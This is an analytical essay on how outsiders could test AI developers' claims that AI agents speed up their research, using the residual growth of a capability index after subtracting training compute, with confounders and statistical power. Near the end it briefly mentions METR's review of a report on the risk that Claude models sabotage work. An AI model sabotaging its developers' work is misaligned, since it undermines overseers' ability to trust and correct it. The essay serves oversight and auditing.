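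The equation is a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard form in economics that has an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. It always allows more labour to make up for a shortage of compute, though with diminishing effect. A strict bottleneck model allows none. If every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, and experiments already occupy all the chips, faster researchers only lengthen the queue. Between these lies a more general form,

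research speedup = (0.55 × uplift^ρ + 0.45)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and research compute. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Greenblatt's equation.

| Assumption, with research compute fixed | Uplift of 2 | Uplift of 4 | Uplift of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict bottleneck (σ = 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Poor substitutes (σ = 0.5) | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
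| Greenblatt (σ = 1) | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Good substitutes (σ = 2) | 1.5 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Greenblatt's form, labour exponent 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Greenblatt's form, labour exponent 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 5.7 |

Apart from the strict bottleneck, the assumptions predict similar residuals for an uplift of 2, between 10 and 13 points. For an uplift of 12, the predictions range from 16 to 46 points. At an elasticity of 0.5, the speedup cannot exceed 1 / 0.45, or about 2.2, however productive the staff become. The largest claims should be the easiest to check, but the predictions for them depend most on an equation that nobody has tested at such values. Greenblatt thinks his form of the equation is roughly right for increases of less than thirtyfold but could fail beyond that.

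Some evidence suggests that compute is a tight constraint. In August 2026, security restrictions cut the share of chips that OpenAI's Astra-class models used for reinforcement learning by 59% within a week. Teams working on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so they evidently had experiments waiting for chips. METR had agents attempt the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts, which METR blamed partly on a setup that encouraged wasteful experiments.

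That waste also suggests how labour could replace compute. With cheap and plentiful labour, a lab can catch bugs before a run starts, stop a failing run early and design smaller experiments to answer the same question. OpenAI's agents are already fairly good at monitoring runs. But small experiments aren't always enough. METR points out that researchers may not know how well a new pretraining method works on a frontier model until they have spent millions of dollars on compute.

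Economists usually estimate this elasticity from how companies change their mix of inputs when relative prices change. That is hard to do for AI companies because there are only a few of them, they pay staff largely in shares whose value has risen enormously, and they get some of their chips through deals with investors that may not reflect market prices. A strict bottleneck seems unlikely for small uplifts, since researchers surely waste some compute today, but the evidence doesn't rule out an elasticity of 0.5 or of 2.

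Research compute doesn't stay fixed in practice, either. If it doubles while uplift rises to 4, Greenblatt's equation gives a speedup of 2.1 × 2^0.45, or 2.9, and only part of that comes from AI. Tadepalli's argument about Anthropic depends on this point.

### Dilution by training compute

In the baseline case, training compute growth still adds 7 points a year to the index. Doubling the residual from 8 to 16 points therefore raises the index's yearly gain only from 15 points to 23, a slope ratio of 1.53. The table uses Greenblatt's equation with research compute held fixed.

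| Labour uplift | Research speedup | Predicted residual | Predicted rise in index | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 10.0 | 17.0 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 11.7 | 18.7 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 17.2 | 24.2 | 1.61 |
| 12 | 3.9 | 31.4 | 38.4 | 2.56 |

Staff who have become twice as productive should therefore raise the slope of the index by only a quarter. Someone who expected the slope to double would wrongly conclude that the staff were exaggerating their speedup.

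The dilution depends on how much of the original gain came from compute. Redwood Research's post assumes that research contributes two thirds of AI progress and training compute one third, so an uplift of 4 makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. In the baseline case, research contributes slightly more than half. If training compute grew only 1.6-fold a year and contributed 2 of the 15 points, doubling the residual would raise the index by 28 points a year, 1.87 times the original gain.

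The uplift needed to double the rate of overall progress can depend heavily on these assumptions. Greenblatt's assumptions require an uplift of about 5.3, while the baseline case requires 6.8. He understands that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would require about 8. Anthropic estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40 if the observed figure was 4. For 40 to be the required uplift in Greenblatt's equation, the labour exponent would have to be about 0.25, which is below the range he considers plausible.

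Greenblatt was very sceptical of Anthropic's estimate, but he suggested charitably that Anthropic may have regarded the survey as mostly a record of impressions, and meant that progress might double by the time staff answered "40". On that reading, the 4 isn't a labour uplift and doesn't belong in the equation.

### Why the residual may not rise in step

Even if the uplift and the equation are both correct, they predict only the current speed of research. The residual can rise by less than that speed implies, for three reasons.

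Research affects the residual only once a released model contains it, so the test detects a speedup late and may underestimate it at first. Suppose that AI doubles research speed on 1 January, and that every model contains the research completed up to six months before its release. A model released that January contains work up to the previous July, and its successor, released a year later, contains work up to the July after the speedup. The successor gains six months of work at the old pace, worth 4 points, and six months at the new pace, worth 8. The residual for the year is 12 points, rather than the 16 that a full year at the new pace would add.

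The delay also affects which AI model gets the credit. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic argued that if AI had contributed to the model's unusually high score, the contribution would have come from earlier models, not Mythos Preview. Greenblatt thought this got the implication backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up even more, and the effect would appear in the next release.

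**Ideas that get harder to find.** Researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, so a company needs more and more effort to keep up the same pace. Suppose that every tenfold gain in efficiency makes further progress about 3.2 times as hard. Suppose also that normal growth in staff and research compute is just enough to offset this, which keeps the residual at 8 points a year. AI then doubles the research effort once and its contribution grows no further. The pace becomes

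residual = 8 × 2 × 10^(−0.5 × lead)

where the lead is the number of powers of ten by which efficiency exceeds what it would have been without AI. At the start, the lead is zero and the residual runs at 16 points a year. As the lead grows, the company reaches harder problems sooner than it would have, and the pace drops. The residual comes to 12.1 points in the first year, 9.2 in the second and 8.4 in the third. The company ends up permanently about 6 points ahead, but it no longer improves any faster than before.

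In this example, a developer could truthfully say in the third year that AI doubles its research effort, yet the test would show almost no change in the residual. The residual stays higher only if AI's contribution keeps growing. If the contribution doubled every year, the residual would settle at about 14 points. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator*, which estimates how much full automation would speed up software progress, likewise treats faster growth in the research workforce as one of the two sources of the speedup.

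Better models could supply that growth if each gain in efficiency added enough research effort to produce the next, harder gain. In a guest essay on Noahpinion, Naam estimates that this feedback would need to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He acknowledges that he could be wrong, because forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. If he is right, AI can raise the residual for as long as companies keep adding other inputs, but the rise shouldn't sustain itself without them.

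Diminishing returns don't show up everywhere. METR estimated from interviews with two prolific contributors that a 1% improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun takes about 16 hours of human work. A language model's estimates were similar and suggested that the figure had stayed fairly steady since January 2025, which METR found somewhat surprising. However, the evidence is thin, and it may not apply well to research on models that take months to train, since the speedrun's model trains in under two minutes.

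**AI help in the earlier period.** Staff usually compare their productivity with what it would be without any AI, but the test compares two periods, and researchers may already have been using AI in the first. If uplift was 1.5 in the earlier period and is 4 now, the relevant increase is 4 / 1.5, or 2.7. The residual should then rise by a factor of 2.7^0.55, or 1.7, from 8 points to 13.7. An analyst who used the full uplift of 4 would expect 17.2 points and wrongly conclude that the developer had exaggerated.

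An earlier baseline reduces this problem. At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly, so models from before 2026 should have benefited little from agent-assisted research. But a baseline that goes further back includes models trained with older methods, and the change to reasoning models in late 2024 altered the slope of the index for reasons unrelated to agent-assisted research.

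### Four possible outcomes

A rise in the residual isn't enough to support a high claim, so the analyst has to compare the residual's size with the prediction. Suppose a developer claims a labour uplift of 12, for which Greenblatt's equation predicts a residual of about 31 points. A residual near 30 points would fit the claim, though something other than AI could have produced it. A residual of 12 points would also be a rise, but it corresponds to a research speedup of 1.5 and a labour uplift of only 2.1. In that case, the developer has overstated its uplift unless compute is a severe bottleneck or much of the effect has yet to appear.

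If the claim is high and the residual stays flat, at least one of the uplift, the equation that converts uplift into speedup, the timing and the estimate of the residual must be wrong. The staff may be 12 times as productive but still have to wait for chips, so their description of their own work is correct even though AI has not sped up the company's progress. A developer who claims a research speedup directly can't cite the chip shortage as a defence, because a speedup figure should already account for it. The argument that the effect is delayed becomes weaker with each new release that doesn't show it.

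A low claim combined with a rising residual could mean that the developer has understated AI's contribution, but it could equally mean that people made a discovery. Anthropic gave the second explanation for Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the earlier trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* recounts that Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances and concluded that they had not had significant help from AI. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* offers other explanations, including an unusually large increase in training compute, which would raise the residual if the analyst underestimated it. A rising residual gives outsiders a reason to ask for training records and accounts of who had the main ideas, but it can't by itself show that the developer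 was hiding anything.

A flat residual is consistent with a low claimed speedup, but it is weak evidence for the claim. An uplift of 1.5 predicts a rise from 8 points to 10, which noise in the scores could easily hide. A flat residual is stronger evidence that the claim is not a large understatement. If AI had made research four times as fast, the residual should have reached 32 points, and only a severe slowdown elsewhere, a long delay or a large error in the compute estimate could have kept it near 8.

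## Other causes that move the residual

A residual of the predicted size supports a developer's claim only if nothing else could have raised it by that much. Something else probably did in 2024, when the yearly gain in the best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 8.3 points to 15.5, well before AI agents did much of the research.

### The acceleration of 2024

Suppose an analyst had run the four-step test at the end of 2025, again assuming that a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. If training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, it explains 7 points a year in both periods, and the residual rises from 1.3 points a year to 8.5, which looks like a 6.5-fold research speedup. If compute grew only 1.6-fold a year, the residual rises from 6.3 to 13.5, which looks like a 2.1-fold speedup. In Greenblatt's equation, these speedups correspond to labour uplifts of 30 and 4 respectively.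 A company that falsely claimed in 2025 that AI had made its staff four times as productive would have passed the test.

A new training method is the more likely cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues found that every model to set a capability record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. In Epoch's later comparison, models without this training improved by only 6 points a year. If AI had been speeding up research in general, these models should have improved faster too, although developers may have put less effort into them.

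Reasoning models could still explain the fitted break in April 2024, even though they arrived in September, because a sudden jump can make the steeper of two joined lines start early. Suppose an imaginary index rises 8.3 points a year from December 2021 to December 2025, with one extra jump of 10 points in mid-September 2024. With evenly spaced data, the best pair of joined lines has slopes of 8.3 and 15.4 points a year and a break around the start of February 2024. Those slopes almost match the real ones, and the break is within Epoch's interval. A 10-point jump is also plausible, since it is equivalent to the roughly tenfold efficiency gain that Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists for early reasoning models.

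A jump can't be the whole explanation, since growth did not fall back afterwards. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 in September 2026, a rise of about 15 points a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributes the fast pace to scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. The index had shown no slowdown by September 2026. Reinforcement learning may still have had room to grow, or AI help may have begun to make up for its fading effect, in which case a real speedup would have left the residual unchanged.

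Epoch AI points out that more reinforcement learning, models that write out their reasoning, and more compute spent on each answer all came within the same few months. The scores can't show how much each one contributed. But none of them is AI help with research, so the test would probably have given a false positive whichever mattered most.

### Data, staff and borrowed ideas

Some of the residual comes from better training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) argued that data had mattered far more than most changes to algorithms. His exceptions were reinforcement learning and a few changes to the later stages of training, which also depend on data. He pointed to Qwen3, a Chinese model family that far outperforms Meta's Llama 2 with nearly the same design and training setup. His argument rests mainly on his experience in the field. The person who reposted the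 essay on a forum later called its title an overclaim and said compute was the main driver of progress.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares small models trained on different combinations of public training recipes and datasets. The experiment used one recipe and one dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale, 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while six years of better recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

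That supports Beren's ranking, but the gains are small compared with the residual. Improving both data and recipes raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, which equals 2 points in the baseline case, where the residual is 8. The experiment also left out post-training, synthetic data and newly bought data. Its results may not carry over to frontier models. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, so filtering may help them more, while many design changes help mainly by making very large runs possible.

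The test mainly needs to separate data improvements the company found from those it bought. A better filter comes from research, and AI may have helped find it. According to the same experiment's write-up, Greenblatt observed that many past data improvements look like things automated researchers could find by trial and error. Buying data is more like buying chips. Epoch AI's survey reports that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs. If such spending suddenly grows faster, the residual rises and the analyst overestimates the AI speedup. Purchase records would show the spending. The developer could also train models with last year's recipe on this year's data, with and without the purchased part, to measure what the purchases added.

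Hiring raises the residual too, as extra research compute does. Doubling the research staff without any AI help could raise it by as much as a labour uplift of 2 would. If a company uses AI instead of hiring, the residual understates AI's contribution. Suppose the company used to add staff every year to keep up the pace as problems got harder. If it stops hiring and AI fills the gap, the residual stays flat even though AI now does much of the work. Either case would show up in monthly figures for research headcount and research compute.

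A developer can also improve by learning from its rivals, through their papers, their former employees or the behaviour of their products. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much progress developers share. They used 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with this equation:

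ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The period effect captures progress common to all developers. By the last of three periods, it had reached 0.69. Dividing that by 0.79 gives the equivalent compute in powers of ten, which works out to 7.5 times as much compute. In the baseline case, this corresponds to more than 5 points a year, over half the residual. But the period effect is an average that includes many small open models, and it doesn't show how much any leading company took from its rivals.

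Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, which would leave little to be explained by ideas, whatever their source. That result depends on an estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, roughly 15 times the middle estimate based on its hardware. When they repeated the analysis without the compute estimates they trusted least, scaling was still the largest factor, but its exact share is doubtful.

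Borrowed ideas inflate the apparent speedup if a developer borrows more in the later period. An analyst can compare the developer's residual with those of its competitors. If all the residuals rise in the same months, as they would when a new method spreads, a shared cause is likely. But the developers may also have begun using AI in their research at about the same time, in which case subtracting the common rise would hide a real speedup. Internal records of where each major method came from would help distinguish borrowing from speedup due to AI.

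### Teachers, longer answers and exam practice

Distillation causes an error when a developer starts using it. Suppose that last year's flagship took 100 units of compute and had no teacher. This year the developer spends 100 units on a teacher that it never releases and 20 on a flagship that learns from it. An analyst who counts only the 20 units sees a fivefold fall in compute and expects capability to fall by 7 points. An analyst who counts all 120 expects it to rise by 0.8. The first analyst's residual is therefore 7.8 points too high, and research appears to have gone almost twice as fast. If the developer distils in the same proportion next year, the error cancels and the residual drops back. A return to undistilled flagships would cause the opposite error and could hide a real speedup.

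Epoch AI thinks distillation is probably less relevant to frontier models, but sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5. It also notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast efficiency gains, so distillation is unlikely to explain most of the residual. The record to ask for is a list of every model whose output went into the training data, with the compute each one took. If a rival owns one of those models, that model's compute won't appear in the developer's accounts, though payments for access might.

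Models can also score higher by writing more before they answer. This takes test-time compute, which is the compute used to run a model after training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that extended thinking multiplies its output by another 10 to 20. Versions with larger token budgets tended to show larger efficiency gains. The test subtracts only the gains that training compute explains, so the gains from writing more tokens stay in the residual. If a developer with a baseline residual of 8 points increased tokens tenfold in one year and gained 4 points from the change, its residual would rise to 12 and its research would appear to have sped up by half.

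Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because their data did not include the compute used for reasoning. When they put the models back, progress at the frontier appeared to depend less on training compute, as one would expect if the reasoning compute had gone uncounted.

Subtracting the whole effect of longer answers would be a mistake too. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, separates using more compute on the same task from using more because the model can now complete larger tasks. The second kind of increase comes with a real gain in capability. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* adds that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks they couldn't have done before with any amount of test-time compute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that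 models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget, so longer answers don't replace training.

A fair comparison would run the old and new models at several token budgets and compare their performance across all of them. A single low budget could hide a speedup, because it may cut off the new model before it finishes a task it could have done. In March 2026, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported results suggesting that even modest limits understate what models can do on cybersecurity tasks.

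Developers can also train models for the kind of task a benchmark contains, without using its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured the effect in 56 pretrained models. At equal pretraining compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 19 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The newer models' lead disappeared after the researchers gave every model the same extra training on similar questions, about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 for mathematics.

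As a check, the team gave only the older models this extra training, and a gap of about the same size appeared between the trained and untrained versions. Memorised answers seem unlikely to explain the result, because on two other benchmarks the newer models had no visible advantage until the team rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format.

An analyst who used those two benchmarks would have counted the newer models' entire lead as an efficiency gain. The newer models were better at the tasks, but that is only weak evidence that research had become faster in general. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied models of up to 70 billion parameters on benchmarks that were mostly older and easier than those that matter in 2026, so the share may be quite different today. In its survey, Epoch AI treats targeting as only a slight reason to be more sceptical of fast progress, because models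 generalise to some extent beyond what they practised. Targeting inflates the estimated speedup when developers do more of it in the later period. An auditor could give both generations of models the same practice before testing them, or use new benchmarks that the developer had never seen. However, suitable practice material is hard to get for many tasks, and practising takes compute.

### What a developer can choose

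A developer can shift the result without changing its research by choosing which models to include. Mertens and colleagues found that models from the same developer differ greatly in efficiency, even after allowing for release dates. A model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. In the baseline case, a 41-fold difference is worth 16 points, or two years of residual. Some of that spread must be error in the compute estimates, but a trend that starts with an inefficient model and ends with an efficient one will still show a false speedup. Withholding the best recent model would hide a real speedup, as METR's higher ratio for Anthropic with unreleased models suggests.

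Epoch AI also warns that more frequent releases can look like faster progress. It corrected for this by filling in daily values between releases and reached the same conclusions about 2024. The best protection against selection is for the developer to set a rule for including models before it sees the scores, and to keep a complete register of its training runs so that outsiders can check that it followed the rule.

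The start of the baseline matters just as much. Suppose a company's index now rises 20 points a year and compute explains 7 of them, leaving a residual of 13. Research is then ten times as fast as the industry's pace before April 2024, when the residual was 1.3 points a year, but only 1.5 times as fast as the pace after that date. An early baseline inflates the speedup because the gains from the move to reasoning models are counted as part of it. A baseline period that contains a large one-off advance hides the speedup.

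Shared progress was also uneven in the data of Mertens and colleagues, who found nearly all of the 7.5-fold gain between the first and second periods and none between the second and third. A developer can easily address this by publishing every model's date, score and compute, so that anyone can recalculate the ratio from any starting point.

The mix of benchmarks can raise or lower the result. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in their index without adding any questions. According to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra leads on mathematics but not on software engineering, so OpenAI's latest gain would look larger on an index with more mathematics. Mertens and colleagues found an 11-fold gain in shared efficiency on a hard mathematics test, compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro. An auditor would want a list of every benchmark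 the company ran, the dates on which it added or dropped each one, and the slope recalculated leaving out each group of benchmarks in turn.

Finally, the company decides what to count as training compute. In the earlier hypothetical example, this choice alone moved the residual between 8.5 and 12 points. A company that counts fast-growing reinforcement learning or synthetic data as research will understate the growth in training compute and overstate the speedup. Counting fast-growing experiments as training has the opposite effect. A ledger of all chip-hours makes either harder to conceal, because hours removed from one category must appear in another.

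A reviewer with access to such records may still be unable to verify them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was about the risk that Claude models might sabotage work, but part of the case depended on how much effective compute had grown between models. Anthropic explained its method and how it had estimated its efficiency gains, but METR could not directly verify the figures. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's written answers. By publication it had spoken to one, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

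The questions did uncover one mistake. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on the models' written reasoning, then investigated further and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. Deliberate omission would be harder to catch. When METR announced the review, it said that it had to assume good faith for many of the answers, and that its practices at the time would not hold up against a developer trying to game them. METR's longer access to Anthropic's data in 2026 makes it harder for Anthropic to keep up a selective account. But outsiders still can't check most of the key evidence because of Anthropic's redactions.

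| Cause | Effect on the apparent AI speedup | Record or check |
|---|---|---|
| New training method | Inflates it when the method arrives; can hide it as the gains fade | Dates and origins of major methods; separate trends for models with and without the method |
| Bought data | Inflates it if purchases grow faster than before | Purchase records; old recipe trained with and without the new data |
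| More staff | Inflates it; hides it if AI replaces hiring | Monthly research headcount |
| Learning from rivals | Inflates it if borrowing increases | Competitors' residuals; records of where methods came from |
| Distillation | Inflates it when the developer adopts distillation; hides it when the developer stops | List of teacher models and their compute |
| More test-time compute | Inflates it; a tight token limit can hide it | Scores of old and new models at several token budgets |
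| Training aimed at benchmarks | Inflates it if targeting increases | Equal practice for both generations; unseen benchmarks |
| Choice of models | Either | Inclusion rule fixed in advance; register of training runs |
| Start of the baseline | Either | Every model's date, score and compute |
| Benchmark mix | Either | Full list of benchmarks; slope without each group |
| Booking of training compute | Inflates it if fast-growing training work is left out; hides it if fast-growing experiments are included | Ledger of all chip-hours |

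## How large a misstatement the test can detect

Even if an auditor obtained all of these records and ruled out every rival cause, the residual would still differ between two periods by chance, because each slope comes from a few imprecise scores. The test can detect a speedup only if it changes the residual by clearly more than chance does.

The test's minimum detectable difference is the smallest true change in the residual that it would detect 80% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5% when nothing has changed.

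### The limit when the analyst knows the compute

Suppose first that the analyst knows exactly how much compute each model took. All the error then comes from the slopes of the index, and a standard formula gives its size:

standard error of a slope = *s* / √(Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)²)

Here *s* is the scatter, the typical distance, in index points, between a score and the fitted line. Each *t*ᵢ is a release date in years, and *t̄* is the average date. The standard error is the typical error in the estimated slope, and about two thirds of estimates fall within one standard error of the true slope. Releases far from the average date make the sum larger, so the same number of models gives a more precise slope when their releases span a longer period.

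In this example, a developer has a scatter of 2 points, with eight evenly spaced releases over the two years before the break and eight more over the year after it. These inputs are illustrative, like those of the baseline case.

1. Before the break, the squared deviations add up to 3.43, and the square root of that is 1.85. The standard error is 2 / 1.85, or about 1.1 points a year.
2. After the break, the sum is 0.86 and its square root 0.93, so the standard error is about 2.2 points a year.
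3. The standard error of the difference between the slopes is √(1.08² + 2.16²), or 2.4 points a year.
4. The minimum detectable difference is 2.8 times that, or about 6.8 points a year.

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. The analyst sets the threshold at 1.96 standard errors because chance alone produces a larger difference only 5% of the time. The true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold for the measured difference to exceed it 80% of the time.

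In the baseline case, the residual is 8 points a year. It would have to reach 14.8 for the test to detect the change reliably, which corresponds to a research speedup of about 1.8. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 and research compute fixed, that speedup requires a labour uplift of about 3. If AI only doubled what the staff get done, the residual would rise by 3.7 points, and the test would detect the change about one time in three.

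A second year of data after the break, with sixteen releases over the two years, lowers the later slope's standard error from 2.2 to 0.8 points and the limit to 3.8 points. The test can then detect a speedup of about 1.5, or a labour uplift of 2.

The ratio also depends on the baseline residual. With the steepest slope estimated by Ho and colleagues, 12.1 points per tenfold increase in compute, the baseline residual is 6.5 points and the one-year limit is a speedup of 2.0. With the shallowest slope, from Llama 3.1, the residual is 10.4 points and the limit is about 1.7.

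The figure of 2.8 applies when the analyst knows the scatter beforehand. Estimating the scatter from the same sixteen releases raises the one-year limit only slightly, from 1.8 to 1.9. Making the two lines meet at the break also has a small effect, lowering the limit from 6.8 points to 6.5. Joined lines can make a one-off jump look like a steeper slope, so separate lines are probably the better choice.

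### Comparison with published scores

A scatter of 2 points is realistic for a single company. Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 reasoning models set records on Epoch AI's index, and their scores lie about 1.2 points from a straight line. Over roughly the same two years, 11 Anthropic models beat all of the company's earlier ones, and their scores lie about 1.7 points from their own line. Four of the 11 came out in the first year and seven in the second, so the assumed number of releases is reasonable too.

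Epoch AI's older fit, which places the bend in April 2024, has a scatter of about 3 points. It includes scores going back to 2021, and Epoch warns that those from before 2023 are imprecise. With the illustrative release dates, the smallest speedup the test can detect after one year is 1.5 if the scatter is 1.2 points, 1.7 if it is 1.7 points, and 2.3 if it is 3 points.

Epoch's resampling provides another check. The middle 90% of its estimates ran from 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier slope and from 13 to 18 for the later one, which implies a standard error of about 1.5 points for each. If the two errors are independent, the minimum detectable difference is about 6 points a year, only slightly less than the 7.1-point acceleration that Epoch found.

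### Adding the error in compute

Outsiders don't know the compute exactly. Suppose they know each period's yearly growth factor with a standard error of 1.5-fold. An error of that size shifts the residual by 10 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 1.8 points, and independent errors in both periods add 2.5 points of error to the difference. Combining these with the 2.4 points from the slopes gives √(2.4² + 2.5²), or 3.5 points, which raises the limit to 9.7 points a year. The smallest detectable speedup is then 2.2, which requires a labour uplift of about 4.

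An error of 1.5-fold is a fair guess for a long period but optimistic for a single recent year. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 0.8 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4's compute and an interval of 2 to 20 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5's. If GPT-5's is also a 90% interval and the errors are independent, the standard error of the yearly growth between these models, which came out 2.4 years apart, is about 1.4-fold. If they had come out one year apart, the standard error would be 2.4-fold.

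The table also includes a case in which the analyst has a compute estimate with Epoch's best grade, "Confident", for every release.

| Data after the break | Knowledge of compute | Detectable rise (points a year) | Research speedup | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | Exact | 6.8 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Two years | Exact | 3.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| One year | Yearly growth to within 1.5-fold | 9.7 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
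| Two years | Yearly growth to within 1.5-fold | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| One year | "Confident" estimate for every release | 11.9 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| Perfect slopes before and after | Yearly growth to within 1.5-fold | 7.0 | 1.9 | 3.1 |

If the compute error stays the same, even perfect knowledge of the index slopes would not bring the limit below 1.9. An outsider who already has a year of scores would therefore gain more from the developer's compute figures than from another year of releases.

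These figures treat compute errors as random. A consistent error in one direction is worse because more data doesn't reduce it. Suppose that after the break the developer's compute grows tenfold a year instead of fivefold, but the analyst keeps assuming fivefold. The index gains an extra 10 × log₁₀(2), or 3 points a year, which raises the residual from 8 points a year to 11. Research then appears to go 1.4 times as fast, even though its speed hasn't changed.

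With one year of data, this mistake raises the chance of a false speedup claim from 2.5% to about 24%. With two years, the chance is about 60%, because the slope estimates are precise enough for a 3-point error to look significant. An unnoticed slowdown in compute growth, from fivefold to 2.5-fold, would hide a real speedup of the same size.

### Shared errors and the choice of break

The formula assumes that each score has its own independent error, but the intervals in Epoch AI's table suggest otherwise. They imply standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points for the record-setting models of 2026, yet the record-setters as a whole lie only 1.2 points from their line. Errors shared by several models would explain this difference. For example, if the index overestimates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, the newest models will all score too high, which will make the line too steep even though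 the scores still lie close to it.

An analyst who estimates the error from the scatter alone will miss shared errors. If these add a standard error of 1.5 points a year to the later slope, the one-year limit rises from 1.8 to 2.0, even when the compute figures are exact.

Choosing the break after seeing the scores also makes false alarms more likely, since the analyst can pick the date where the slope changed most by chance. Anthropic tries three breaks. If the three results were independent and an analyst reported only the largest, the false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to 14%. The results share most of their data, so the true rate would be lower. Using a stricter significance threshold for each break would bring the rate back to 5%, but would raise the one-year limit to about 2.0.

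Ho and colleagues, who searched for the break in their simulations, report much more encouraging results. Their public summary says the method reliably detects a twofold speedup within two to three months. But they simulated about 60 models a year, far more than one company releases, and doubled the rise of the whole index, not just the residual. They also counted an acceleration as detected when the slope ratio passed a threshold, a rule that raised false alarms in 14% to 54% of simulations with no acceleration, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period.

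Accepting their average false-alarm rate of 38% would make the test much more sensitive. In the illustrative case, the multiplier would fall from 2.8 to about 1.15, and an analyst could detect a rise as small as 2.8 points instead of 6.8. That false-alarm rate may be acceptable for an early warning, but not for accusing a company of a false statement.

The same simulations support the formula, though. If releases come at a steady rate, the standard error of a slope is proportional to the scatter divided by the period's length raised to the power 1.5. With eight times the scatter, the analyst should need a period 8^(2/3) = 4 times as long to reach the same precision. When Ho and colleagues raised the noise eightfold, detection took 4.1 times as long on average.

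A real speedup may also start too gradually to leave a clear break. Epoch AI points out that its method assumes a single break, whereas real accelerations might be more continuous. Suppose research speed rises steadily from its old level to twice that over the year after the break. Fitting a straight line to the year gives the average residual, 12 points, and an apparent speedup of 1.5. By December, the developer could truthfully say that its research goes twice as fast, but the test would probably not detect any change.

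Gradual growth is plausible if better models speed up the work on their successors. A rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) suggests that these feedback loops can't yet sustain an acceleration by themselves, but appear to be getting stronger. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that even a self-sustaining loop can at first grow too slowly to distinguish from an ordinary acceleration. It argues that the slope of a benchmark trend can't settle whether a loop is self-sustaining, and calls for estimates of the loop's strength over several development cycles.

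### Two false claims

Finding out whether the residual rose is different from finding out whether it rose as much as a developer claimed. A claimed speedup of *R* predicts that the later residual is *R* times the earlier one, so the prediction also multiplies any error in the earlier residual by *R*:

standard error of the comparison = √(later error² + (*R* × earlier error)²)

Suppose a developer claims a research speedup of 3 when the truth is 1.5. The claim implies a residual of 24 points, but the true residual is 12. With one year of data and exact compute figures, the standard error of the comparison is √(2.16² + (3 × 1.08)²), or 3.9 points. The 12-point gap is about three times the standard error, so the analyst has an 87% chance of detecting the overstatement.

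Now suppose the developer claims a speedup of 1.2 when the true speedup is 2. The claim predicts a residual of 9.6 points, and the true residual is 16. The gap is only 6.4 points, but the error is also smaller, at 2.5 points, because the analyst multiplies the baseline error by a smaller claimed speedup. The analyst has a 72% chance of catching the understatement.

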